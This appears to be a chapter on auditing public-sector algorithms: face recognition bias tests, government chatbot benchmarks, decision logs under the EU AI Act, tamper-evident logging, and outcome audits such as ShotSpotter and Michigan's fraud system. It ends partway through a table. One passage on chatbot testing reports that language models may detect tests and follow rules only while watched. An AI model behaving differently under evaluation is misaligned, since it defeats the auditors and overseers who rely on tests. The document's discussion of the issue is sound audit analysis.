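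The makeup of the gallery explains part of these gaps. False matches occur mostly within a group, and the gallery has 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 East European women, so an East Asian woman has about 3.4 times as many chances to resemble someone in it. Dividing the 200-fold gap by 3.4 leaves a gap of roughly 60-fold that probably comes from the program. The gallery has only 10,675 West African women, so the same correction raises their gap from 19-fold to about 50-fold. These figures are rough, but they illustrate why NIST warns against applying its search results to other galleries.

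One-to-one comparisons avoid this problem because they involve no gallery. Grother presented results for a 2023 program from the company Innovatrics, with a threshold meant to allow about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. Among Polish men aged 20 to 35, about one in 16,000 comparisons of different people produced a match. The figure was one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. NIST had reported in 2019 that false match rates varied much more between groups than missed match rates did.

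A low error rate for one comparison can still produce many false alarms in a search. If a program compares the probe with each of N stored photographs and each comparison has a probability f of a false match, then:

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

Grother's example is a casino that checks its visitors against 500 known cheats. If the false match rate f is one in a million per comparison, about one search in 2,000 gives a false alarm, or five a day with 10,000 visitors. A gallery ten times as large would give about 50 a day. Some search programs instead keep a roughly constant false alarm rate as the gallery grows, and only testing can show which kind an institution has bought.

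### Britain's police database

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, does similar work on systems used by police, and the *Bridges* ruling made such tests hard for forces to avoid. An NPL study for London's Metropolitan Police (National Physical Laboratory, 2023) covered live cameras, searches after an event, and checks started by an officer on the spot.

On 4 December 2025, the Home Office published NPL's test of a more widely used system, a program from the company Cognitec. All British police forces can use it to search the Police National Database, which has about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

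The National Physical Laboratory's (NPL's) *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test using photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras and the rest police cadets under 18. The group included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 White people. NPL added about 180,000 real custody photographs to the search gallery, with equal numbers from each combination of sex and these three ethnic groups. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers who were not. For 28 photographs with odd results, such as a failure to find the eyes, staff could mark the eyes by hand and search again. NPL disclosed this, as any tester should, because correcting only the results that look wrong can make a system seem more accurate than it is.

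With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns candidates, even when the person is not in the gallery. NPL therefore repeated the analysis at five thresholds:

| Threshold | Hit rate, everyone | False alarms, everyone | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
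| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

A police force could truthfully say that the program raised no false alarms for any group or that it found the right person at least 99% of the time, but not both at the same threshold. At 0.90, the program raised no false alarms but missed 8% of the people it should have found. Its hit rate was 87% for Black people, 91% for White people and 98% for Asian people. At 0.80, the hit rates were nearly equal, but false alarms fell almost entirely on Asian and Black people.

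Even the size of the racial gap depends on how one measures it. At a threshold of 0.80, the false alarm rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for White people, a difference of about 5 percentage points. At 0.70, it was about four times the rate for White people, but the difference was 39 points. Someone who looked only at the ratio might therefore conclude that the lower threshold was fairer. The ratio of 140 is also very imprecise, because White people had almost no false alarms at 0.80.

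The result for Black women is more reliable. NPL gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points for their 9.9% rate, so the true rate for people like these volunteers is probably between 5% and 15%. The measured rate for Black men was 0.4%. An audit that compared only ethnic groups would have missed this difference.

NPL's definition of fairness is less convincing. One way a system can meet it is by showing no statistically significant differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.85, the false alarm rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White people, and NPL judged that the variation was not statistically significant. The sample included only 60 Black women, so this is weak evidence that the system treats the groups alike.

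### The threshold the police use

The Home Office did not state the operational threshold in its summary, but it wrote that at the setting police use, the program finds a person who is in the gallery in over 99% of searches. Given NPL's figures, that hit rate is too high for a threshold of 0.85 or 0.90, so the police must be using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, or none. The false alarm rate for Black women is about 10% to 72% at thresholds in that range, and 100% with no threshold. The Home Office described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", but the bias appeared at every threshold NPL tested that is compatible with the Home Office's hit rate.

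The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test gallery, so a threshold that looks safe in the test may not be safe in a national database. If the program follows the formula that NIST uses, the 0.2% false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19% with 19 million photographs. This estimate is rough because false matches cluster on particular people and NPL did not test how this program behaves as the gallery grows.

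The results also depend on the mix of people in the gallery and in the searches. Black women made up a sixth of the test gallery but only about 1% of arrests in the figures NPL used, so a gallery of custody photographs would offer fewer chances to mistake one Black woman for another. NPL did examine what would happen if the mix of people police search for matched arrests. Black women would be about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70, while white men would be 69% of the people searched for and 29% of those candidates. With no threshold, Black women would be 4% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 47%. A threshold therefore makes the list of false candidates less balanced, although it reduces their number for every group.

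In response, the police reissued training and guidance that remind staff to check every candidate by eye, and updated their equality assessments. The Home Office bought a new algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and planned to trial it in operation in early 2026. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the searches. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) covers NPL's test of an Idemia program intended for a new national matching service.

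None of these measures required anyone to read Cognitec's code. But a test result doesn't make an institution change its settings. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use the system despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. NPL's table makes the complaint understandable, since a stricter threshold gives investigators fewer names, but it also shows who a looser threshold would harm.

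The data protection regulator could have pressed for a change, but it learned of the bias only about a week before the results came out. The Home Office had commissioned the testing in winter 2023. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. When a system affects people's rights this much, the contract for testing it should require the tester to send serious findings to the regulator as soon as it has confirmed them.

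### Testing chatbots about public services

For a chatbot, the known answers come from official guidance. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), researchers at the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, and several universities tested 11 language models this way. According to the Open Data Institute, they generated more than 22,000 questions that a member of the public might ask, such as how to apply for Universal Credit, and paired them with answers from the government website GOV.UK. They measured the accuracy and length of the models' answers and how often a model declined to answer.

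The Open Data Institute found that small and openly available models could compete with large commercial ones. It also found that the quality of answers varied widely, with enough poor answers to make the models hard to rely on. For rights, this variation matters more than average accuracy. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time might make small mistakes on every subject, or it might misinform almost everyone who asks about bereavement benefits. Auditors should therefore report results by topic and give most weight to topics where a wrong answer could cost someone money or make them miss a deadline.

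The benchmark tested general models, not a government's own service. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, uses only guidance published on GOV.UK. Its developers report in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) that its accuracy rose from 76% in their earliest test to 90%. Canada's equivalent reached 96.7% in a trial with 3,222 questions, according to Canada.ca (2025). These figures don't show which service is better. The British assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, and many of the answers they marked inaccurate addressed part of the question. A fair comparison would need the same questions and marking rules.

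Both figures also come from the institutions that run the services. When GOV.UK Chat launched in May 2026, the tax expert Dan Neidle said it had given misleading answers about eligibility for tax-free childcare and about capital gains tax, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). A few examples cannot show how common such errors are, but they are consistent with the 90% score, which leaves one answer in ten below standard. A specialist who knows where the rules are difficult can find serious errors with far fewer questions than a random sample would need.

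Testing a chatbot also differs from testing a face recognition program because the same question can get different answers. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong income limit for a benefit one time in ten. An auditor who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the error. Asking ten times raises the chance of catching it to 65%, and asking 29 times raises it to 95%. For high-stakes questions, the auditor should repeat each question and report how often the answer was wrong, because a single result is partly luck. Rewording the question, for example by adding that the person is a widow or by using imperfect English, can reveal whether some people get worse advice than others.

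A provider may update the model behind a chatbot, changing its answers without any decision by the public body. GOV.UK Chat's developers attribute part of its improvement to better underlying models, but a later update could make some answers worse. An auditor should keep a fixed set of questions and ask them again after every update. Some of the questions should stay secret, for the same reason that NIST keeps its test photographs secret.

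Recent language models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, reported in December 2026 that such suspicion is common in these models.

A model might behave differently if it detects signs of a test. This is less of a worry for a question about childcare costs, which looks the same whether an auditor or a parent asks it. A model that lacks the income limit also can't get the answer right by changing its behaviour. The risk is more serious for agents that handle case files or send messages, because they might follow rules during a test that they would break in ordinary use. Auditors can reduce the risk by using realistic cases, sending them through the public service at ordinary times, and comparing the results with what the system did in real cases, but the model may still detect the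 test.

### From test results to real decisions

Black-box tests show how a system behaved on the inputs the auditor tried, but seldom why. NIST suggests that a face recognition program may produce more false matches for a group because its developer trained it on too few faces from that group. Grother reports that some Chinese programs have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits this explanation. An auditor would need the training data to confirm it for a particular product, but a police force can raise the match threshold or change supplier without knowing the cause.

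The images used in real searches may also be poorer than those used in the test. NPL's photographs were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas the police often search with images from security cameras, doorbells and dashboard cameras. Grother gives an example of a 32 by 24 pixel face image that gets a high similarity score against a different person. NPL acknowledges that poorer photographs can change the scores and may call for a different threshold. Its hit rate of over 99% therefore doesn't show how well the system handles a blurred doorbell image. Forces would learn more from a test that used pictures like the ones they submit.

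The Home Office's main reassurance is that a trained operator and an investigating officer must look at every candidate. NPL did not test this step. Grother warns that people find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces, and that software outperforms them most when they are tired, rushed, untrained or looking at a group they are not used to. Officers who are less used to Black women's faces might therefore be worst at rejecting the false candidates the program produces most often. This is a guess, but an auditor could test it by adding known false candidates to the lists officers review and counting how many they accept from each group. Grother cites the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, which both followed face recognition searches in systems that relied on human review.

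Finally, the program tested has to be the one used in real searches. NIST tests prototypes that developers choose to submit, which may differ from the products they sell. NPL tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's program and identified it as the version the police were using. A person whose photograph came up in a search last year would need a record of the version and threshold used in that search to know whether NPL's figures apply to their case.

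## What a decision log must record

A decision log is a record that a system makes automatically each time it produces a result. It should include the system version and threshold used for a search. With a good log, an auditor can work out months later what happened in one person's case without reading any code. Many institutions don't have one. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the lack of effective logging among the organisational obstacles to auditing AI.

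Suppose a city's program scores benefit claimants for fraud risk. The city investigates a claimant in March, and the claimant complains in November. To reconstruct the decision, an auditor needs eight pieces of information.

| Field | Example entry | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 10:42 | Which rules and benefit rates applied? |
| Case identifier | 48213 | Whose case was it, and what happened to them afterwards? |
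| Inputs as received | Income €1,430, household of one, two missed appointments | Did the program misjudge the facts, or did it have the wrong facts? |
| System version | Fingerprint of the program and model | Do earlier test results apply to this decision? |
| Settings and threshold | Flag at 0.70 or above | Would a different setting have spared this person? |
| Output | Score 0.74, flagged | Did the official follow the system or depart from it? |
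| Official's action | Officer 17 opened an investigation at 10:44 | Who decided, and how long after seeing the score? |
| Override and reason | None | When officials depart from the output, do they have good grounds? |

The log has to preserve the inputs as they were when the program used them, because case files change. If an official corrected the claimant's household size in May, the file would look right in November and the high score would look like a fault in the model. Inputs include whatever the program fetched from other databases and whatever staff typed in. Some systems omit inputs, such as one in Barcelona that kept no record of search terms.

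A version number is often too vague, since a supplier can patch a program without changing the number. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a software package that silently loads only some of its rules, so its name and version don't accurately describe what is running. Most of this problem can be solved with a fingerprint, a short code that a hash function computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different code. The city should fingerprint the program, the model's weights and the settings file. If a language model runs on a provider's servers, the city can fingerprint only the instructions it writes for the model, and has to rely on the provider's name for the model version.

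Reliable version records also show when an audit has gone out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings about leading AI companies should lapse automatically once the key assumptions behind the findings no longer hold. A city could likewise let its audit findings lapse whenever the fingerprint of its fraud model changes.

The output field should contain the score as well as the flag. An auditor who has everyone's scores can calculate who would have been flagged at a threshold of 0.75, which is impossible if the log contains only "yes" or "no". The log must also include the people the program did not flag, whose scores Nissewaard threw away.

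Institutions probably neglect the last two fields most, because the official's action is often stored in a different computer system from the score. Without them, an auditor can't tell whether human review changes anything. If officers followed 3,990 of 4,000 flags, typically within two minutes, the review is probably a formality. Officers may also dismiss flags more readily for some groups than for others, in which case the process discriminates even if the scores don't. The reasons for overrides help auditors distinguish good judgement from favouritism, although an officer can always enter a vague reason such as "other information".

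### Replaying past decisions

An auditor can check a log by having the institution run old cases again, which is called replay. The auditor draws a random sample of case identifiers, because an institution that picked its own sample could leave out cases that reflect badly on it. The institution then loads the stored version of the program, and the auditor checks that its fingerprint matches the one in the log. The program processes the logged inputs under the logged settings, and the auditor compares the new outputs with the old ones.

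If 300 replayed cases produce no mismatch, the rule for error-free tests gives an upper limit on the true mismatch rate:

3 / 300 = 0.01, or 1%

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. In a city that makes 40,000 decisions a year, the stored program could still fail to reproduce almost 400 of them. A single mismatch in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the auditor should find out what caused the mismatch. The log may have missed an input, someone may have changed a result by hand, or the city may have stored the wrong version.

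Replaying a small sample of decisions is a poor way to find rare problems. If someone had tampered with ten of the 40,000 decisions, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them only about 7% of the time. But rerunning a scoring model usually takes little computation, so auditors often have little reason to stop at 300. Sampling makes more sense when each case costs money to replay or when someone has to retrieve paper files.

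Language models are hard to replay because their answers vary and the provider may have withdrawn the version that gave the original answer. If the city trains a model itself, it must keep the trained model, not only the means of training it again.

Kroll and colleagues describe a person picked for a tax audit or a search who wonders whether the rule chose them or an official singled them out on a whim. If replaying the stored program on the same inputs flags the same person, the rule is at least enough to explain the selection. When the rule includes a random draw, the log must also record the draw, or an official could keep drawing until the preferred name came up.

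However, a decision can be reproduced exactly and still be wrong or unlawful. Spain's BOSCO program would presumably have refused the same widows every time. Replay also reuses the logged inputs without checking them, so it would reproduce the claimant's score of 0.74 without revealing that the household had two members. Matching outputs also cannot establish whether the city may legally use missed appointments as a sign of fraud.

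### The AI Act's logging duties

European law requires logs for high-risk AI but leaves most of their contents open. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of the Act. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

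Article 12 of the Act specifies minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, but not for other systems, such as those that allocate benefits. Biometric identification logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data for searches that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the results. This minimum is weak because it omits the software version, the threshold and the similarity score. It also omits the inputs for searches that found no match, so an auditor could not rerun those searches to look for missed matches.

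Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years. A city that deleted its logs after six months could therefore have no record in November of what its fraud model did in March, even though it could still explain how the model was designed to work. Six months is arguably not "appropriate" for a benefits system if people can still appeal after that, and a careful institution would keep its logs at least until the deadline for appeals has passed.

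Article 21 lets a competent authority obtain a provider's logs through a reasoned request, again only if the provider controls them. It gives no such right to a claimant or to an auditor the city has hired. When police use face recognition on recorded images, Article 26 also requires them to document each use in the police file and show this documentation to the market surveillance and data protection authorities on request.

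*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in 2026, left these logging duties unchanged but postponed them, along with the other high-risk requirements, to December 2027 for listed uses. It kept the August 2030 deadline for most systems that public authorities already have. It also provides for European Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 12, and requires the Commission to pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities. Those guidelines could supply the list of fields that the Act lacks.

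A technical standard could do so too. ISO/IEC 24970, which StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists as a final draft, describes common capabilities and requirements for logging, and an information model to support them. The preceding draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), was open for voting until February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that by June the text had reached the final draft stage and a companion European standard, EN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. Neither was finished. The European standard matters more for compliance because a provider that follows it will be able to claim a presumption of conformity with the Act.

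iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the logging standard, which leaves less than six months before the duties begin to apply. The draft of EN 18229-1 relies on risk management to identify which events a system should log, according to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*. That is sensible for a standard that covers everything from exam marking to border control, but a provider that overlooks a risk may not log evidence of it. A public body buying a system now should write the eight fields into the contract.

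### Logs that the operator can rewrite

In many institutions, the staff who run a system can also edit its log. An official who wanted to hide a mistake could change the claimant's logged inputs, rerun the program and save the new score. An auditor who replayed the decision would then get the same score, because replay compares the log only with the program. The auditor could also compare the log with the letter the claimant received, but most entries have no such outside copy.

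Chained fingerprints make this kind of change detectable. The system computes a fingerprint of each entry, combines it with the previous link in the chain, and fingerprints the result:

link n = H(fingerprint of entry n, link n − 1)

H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 500, link 500 and every later link change too. A person who controls the whole log could hide a change by recomputing all the links in seconds. But if the city sends its latest link to the national audit office every evening, anyone can later compare that copy with the city's log. A link is only a few dozen characters long and contains no readable personal data, so receiving it creates almost no burden or privacy risk for the audit office.

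The alternative is outside custody, in which another body receives a full copy of each entry as soon as the system creates it. The copy also preserves entries that are later deleted from the original log, whereas a chain can only prove that they are missing. The drawback is that outside custody creates a second store of sensitive data.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposal grades evidence by who could still falsify it without detection:

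| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own account of what it did | The system itself, its operator or its provider |
| 1 | Ordinary logs under the provider's control | The operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed entries in a chained log, with an outside witness | A provider that fabricates an entry before adding it to the log |
| 3 | Entries from protected hardware that certifies which program ran | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection |

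An audit gets two more grades from 0 to 3, one for the auditor's independence from the institution and one for how much any AI the auditor uses differs from the audited system. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit that relied on the system's own account would get 0, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum of 2 on each scale for high-risk systems.

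In one model, an internal team checks an AI agent using a second agent from the same model family and ordinary provider logs. The team finds and reports 5.9% of two kinds of fault that the first agent missed, though this figure depends on assumed values and could be far off. Whatever values are assumed, the team never detects an operator's later changes to the log, because nothing in an ordinary log reveals them.

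Taking the lowest of the three grades usefully warns readers about impressive mandates with poor evidence, but it discards information. An independent auditor and an internal team with the same ordinary logs could both get a 1, although the independent auditor would probably report more of what it found. Readers should therefore look at all three grades. The proposal is meant for agents, and under it a conventional audit is enough for a model that only scores applications for a human to decide. That standard of evidence seems too lax, because an official can rewrite a fraud score as easily as an agent's record.

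Grade 2 seems a realistic aim for systems that seriously affect rights. Grade 3 needs special hardware, and cryptographic proofs about models are harder still. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, and they consider their own top two levels not yet feasible even at the leading AI companies.

A tamper-proof log can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a service that fingerprinted public web pages and, at 74 addresses, stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its own size limit. Each fingerprint was correct, but possibly for only part of a page. They propose that every important record state whether the recording finished, which population it covers, and what it leaves out and why. An auditor of the city's fraud model could check the population covered by comparing the number of log entries with the number of people receiving benefits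 that month.

### Privacy costs

A log with all eight fields duplicates some of the most sensitive data a city holds, including people's incomes, households and suspected offences. More staff may be able to read it, and an attacker who gets in finds everything in one place. The log also records what each official did, minute by minute, which a manager could use to push them to work faster. A system that books library appointments does not justify these risks, but the case for a detailed log gets stronger the more a system can affect people's rights.

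The simplest protection is for the city to restrict access to auditors and a few named staff, and to record each time they read the log. Pseudonyms such as case numbers hide people from a casual reader, but a date of birth, a household type and an income may be enough to identify someone in a small town. Removing those details would make replay impossible.

Deletion dates limit how much a leak can expose, and they work with a chained log. When an entry expires, the city deletes its contents and keeps its fingerprint, so the rest of the chain can still be checked. The city should add a long random number to each entry before computing the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the contents. Otherwise, someone could recover a short entry by guessing its contents until the fingerprints matched.

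Auditors also don't need every entry for the same length of time. The city could keep all full entries until the deadline for appeals has passed, and after that only a random sample, which an outsider should draw. A thousand entries out of 40,000 would be plenty for replaying 300 cases but too few for most comparisons between groups. Before deleting the rest, the city should therefore record how many people in each group the program scored, flagged and cleared.

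Such counts may require data on ethnicity or disability, which European law protects especially strictly. The 2026 amendments give deployers of high-risk systems the legal basis that providers already had for processing such data to detect and correct bias, when this is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. A city can therefore no longer assume that privacy law forbids it from checking whether its fraud model treats ethnic groups differently.

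## Audits built on case records and outcomes

Even an institution that never kept a proper decision log usually has case records of what officials decided and what happened afterward. An auditor can use these records to measure how a system treated thousands of real people, without reading its code or querying it. Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, let an outside auditor do this with five years of its records.

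*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one jobseeker with one vacancy and shows how far the jobseeker got. The results came out in August 2026. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, the auditing firm whose method the audit followed. An EU research project funded the work and limited it to questions of bias.

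The agency fills vacancies in seven stages. An employer sends a vacancy to the agency, which assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms and runs a search on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. TalentClue returns a list of profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire. The company behind TalentClue did not disclose to the agency or the auditor how the platform matches and ranks candidates.

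### Equal overall, unequal in the middle

The main measure was the disparate impact ratio. For vacancies paying €15,000 to €24,000 a year, analysts shortlisted women in 7.43% of records and men in 9.45%:

disparate impact ratio = 7.43 / 9.45 = 0.786

Analysts shortlisted about 74 women per 1,000 records, compared with about 95 men. The ratio is just under the usual warning level of 0.80, which comes from 1978 US employment guidelines. Neither EU nor Spanish law sets such a threshold.

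| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Yet women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those shares imply that women were hired at about 0.93 times the rate of men, so an auditor who checked only the overall result would have passed the agency. Galdón-Clavell's central argument is that auditors should therefore measure every stage. The table supports this, but the equality in hiring is less certain than it appears, because "hired" is only a status in the agency's files and the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions.

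The standard significance tests also make the gaps in shortlisting look more certain than they are, because they treat each record as independent when one jobseeker can appear in many. The salary comparison must leave out many records, because analysts shortlisted men in 11.89% of all records, a higher rate than in any of the three salary bands.

Small groups are even harder to assess. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates in ten of 285 records (3.51%), and those 285 records may represent far fewer people. Galdón-Clavell rightly calls that result indicative. The paper also counts 242 candidates from outside the EU and says the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers, but one candidate out of 242 would be 0.4%. At least one of those numbers must be wrong or refer to a different set of records.

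### Platform, staff or applicants

Galdón-Clavell could not determine whether the platform, the analysts or the pool of applicants caused the gaps. The data contained nothing on qualifications, skills or experience, so a woman and a man in the same salary band might have been very different candidates. The paper reports that 24% of records lacked gender and 14.5% lacked country of origin. But it also counts more than 240,000 records each for men and women, which would leave almost none without a gender, so the 24% may refer to something else. TalentClue lets users filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of whether analysts did so or which candidates searches left out.

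Measuring each stage narrows the possible causes. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those on shortlists. The drop came after the search, so the analysts may have caused it. The same drop would also occur if TalentClue ranked women lower and analysts read only the top of the list, or if there was a shortage of women with the required qualifications.

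Education is another possible explanation. Analysts shortlisted candidates with higher education 40% to 42% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. Women were a majority in several of the higher education categories, so passing over overqualified candidates would disadvantage women even if no analyst considered their sex.

An auditor could use tests to distinguish some of these causes without source code. With permission to run searches, the auditor could add pairs of invented profiles, identical except for sex, to a test copy of TalentClue and compare their positions in the results. The auditor could then give several analysts the same profiles in different orders and see whether the order changed the shortlist.

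The complete absence of people aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, might be easier to explain. Either they never registered, searches excluded them, or someone removed them when preparing the data. The agency could probably find out which by checking its registration files.

The records show that the gap between men and women in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. The lower overall rate would have narrowed the gap by itself, but only to about 3.3 points if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same, so women's relative position probably improved. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies should monitor such figures continuously. This is sensible advice, though firms like Eticas could sell that monitoring as a service.

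### ShotSpotter and the missing outcomes

The Chicago Office of Inspector General used case records to check how often ShotSpotter alerts led police to evidence of a gun crime. ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects sounds like gunfire so that police can go to the spot. The office's report, *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), covers 50,176 confirmed alerts to which the city sent officers between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those outcomes indicated evidence of a gun crime.

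The report calculates a success rate of 9.1% by dividing the 4,556 alerts that led to documented evidence of a gun crime by all alerts. This calculation counts the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome as failures. Excluding them raises the rate to 10.9%. Assuming that all of them led to evidence raises it to 25.7%, which still leaves about three in four alerts with no documented evidence.

That does not mean three in four were false alarms, because a person can fire a gun and leave before officers arrive, and officers may not find the casings. SoundThinking, the company behind the system, argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector general audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked, and did so with incomplete data. The company is right about the scope, but a city paying for the tool has good reason to care what its use achieves. The police department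 was also responsible for many of the gaps in the data. The inspector general said that if the department had better evidence of the system's value, its record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis", according to PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*.

The 9.1% would have been easier to interpret alongside the rate at which officers find evidence after emergency calls about gunfire. If that rate is also about 9%, the system's alerts are about as reliable as residents' reports. Auditors would also need to look for shootings that the microphones missed, perhaps by checking hospital admissions for gunshot wounds against the list of alerts.

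The effect on people nearby was harder to measure. The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime* reports that 1,056 alerts appeared to lead directly to an investigatory stop. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* also found evidence that frequent alerts in an area had changed how some officers perceived and dealt with the people there, an effect that an audit of the software's accuracy could not have revealed.

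The report made no recommendations, and the city had recently extended its three-year, $33 million ShotSpotter contract to 2023, according to Reason's *Chicago Audit Finds ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence of Gun Crimes*. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024, under a mayor who had campaigned against it.

### Michigan decides its fraud cases again

Having staff decide individual cases again can show that the original decisions were wrong, which a replay cannot do. Michigan's unemployment agency did this with cases its computer system had flagged as fraud, of which there were 53,633 between October 2013 and August 2015. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that the agency and the US Department of Labor re-examined 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraudulent.

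The 93% applies to cases that the computer decided alone. The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had also been involved. By May 2017 it had reviewed roughly half of these and reversed about 44% of the ones it reviewed, according to the Associated Press (2017). Human involvement may have cut the error rate by half, but nobody had assigned cases at random, so staff may have handled different kinds of case. Errors were still common even when staff were involved.

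By August 2017 the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. It reversed about 44,000 and began refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). An auditor who counted only successful appeals would have missed all of these cases. A low appeal rate is weak evidence that decisions are right, because people may fail to appeal when they did not see or understand the notice or could not afford help.

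The review showed that the accusations were wrong, but not why the system made them. Internal records that the *Detroit Free Press* obtained under the state's freedom of information law provided part of the explanation. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, the records pointed to a major fault in importing data into the $47 million system, which therefore often accused people without all the information it needed. Someone reading only the code that decided what counted as fraud might have missed this fault.

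The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later committed itself to its new practices in a legal agreement, after people had gone years without their money. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the agreement.

A much smaller review could have prevented most of this. If 93% of the computer's findings were wrong from the start, an auditor who checked ten at random in the first month would have had a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least six wrong. When a system can take away people's income, the institution should have someone outside the programme redo a few dozen cases in the first weeks. This would catch a fault that affects most cases, though not one that affects one case in a thousand.

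### The Dutch student grants

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, paid a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents. To find students who only claimed to have moved out, it gave each recipient between 0 and 180 risk points based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. The scoring rule did not include ethnicity or origin. Officials then reviewed the list and chose whom to investigate. An outside firm visited those students, and DUO could reclaim the grant and impose a fine.

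In June 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 court cases (98%) involved a student with a migrant background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). They had approached 70 lawyers who had defended students, and 32 supplied information on the cases. The survey covered only students who went to court and whose lawyers chose to reply, so it could not measure how DUO treated students in general, but the result was strong enough to justify a proper audit.

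DUO did not know its students' origins, so the accounting firm PwC used migration statistics for postcodes instead. PwC concluded that it could not establish with full certainty that DUO had treated equal cases equally. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then linked DUO's records to its own data on where students and their parents were born. It returned only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses these totals to trace the make-up of the group through each step. It counts students as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

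| Step, 2014 | Students | Non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
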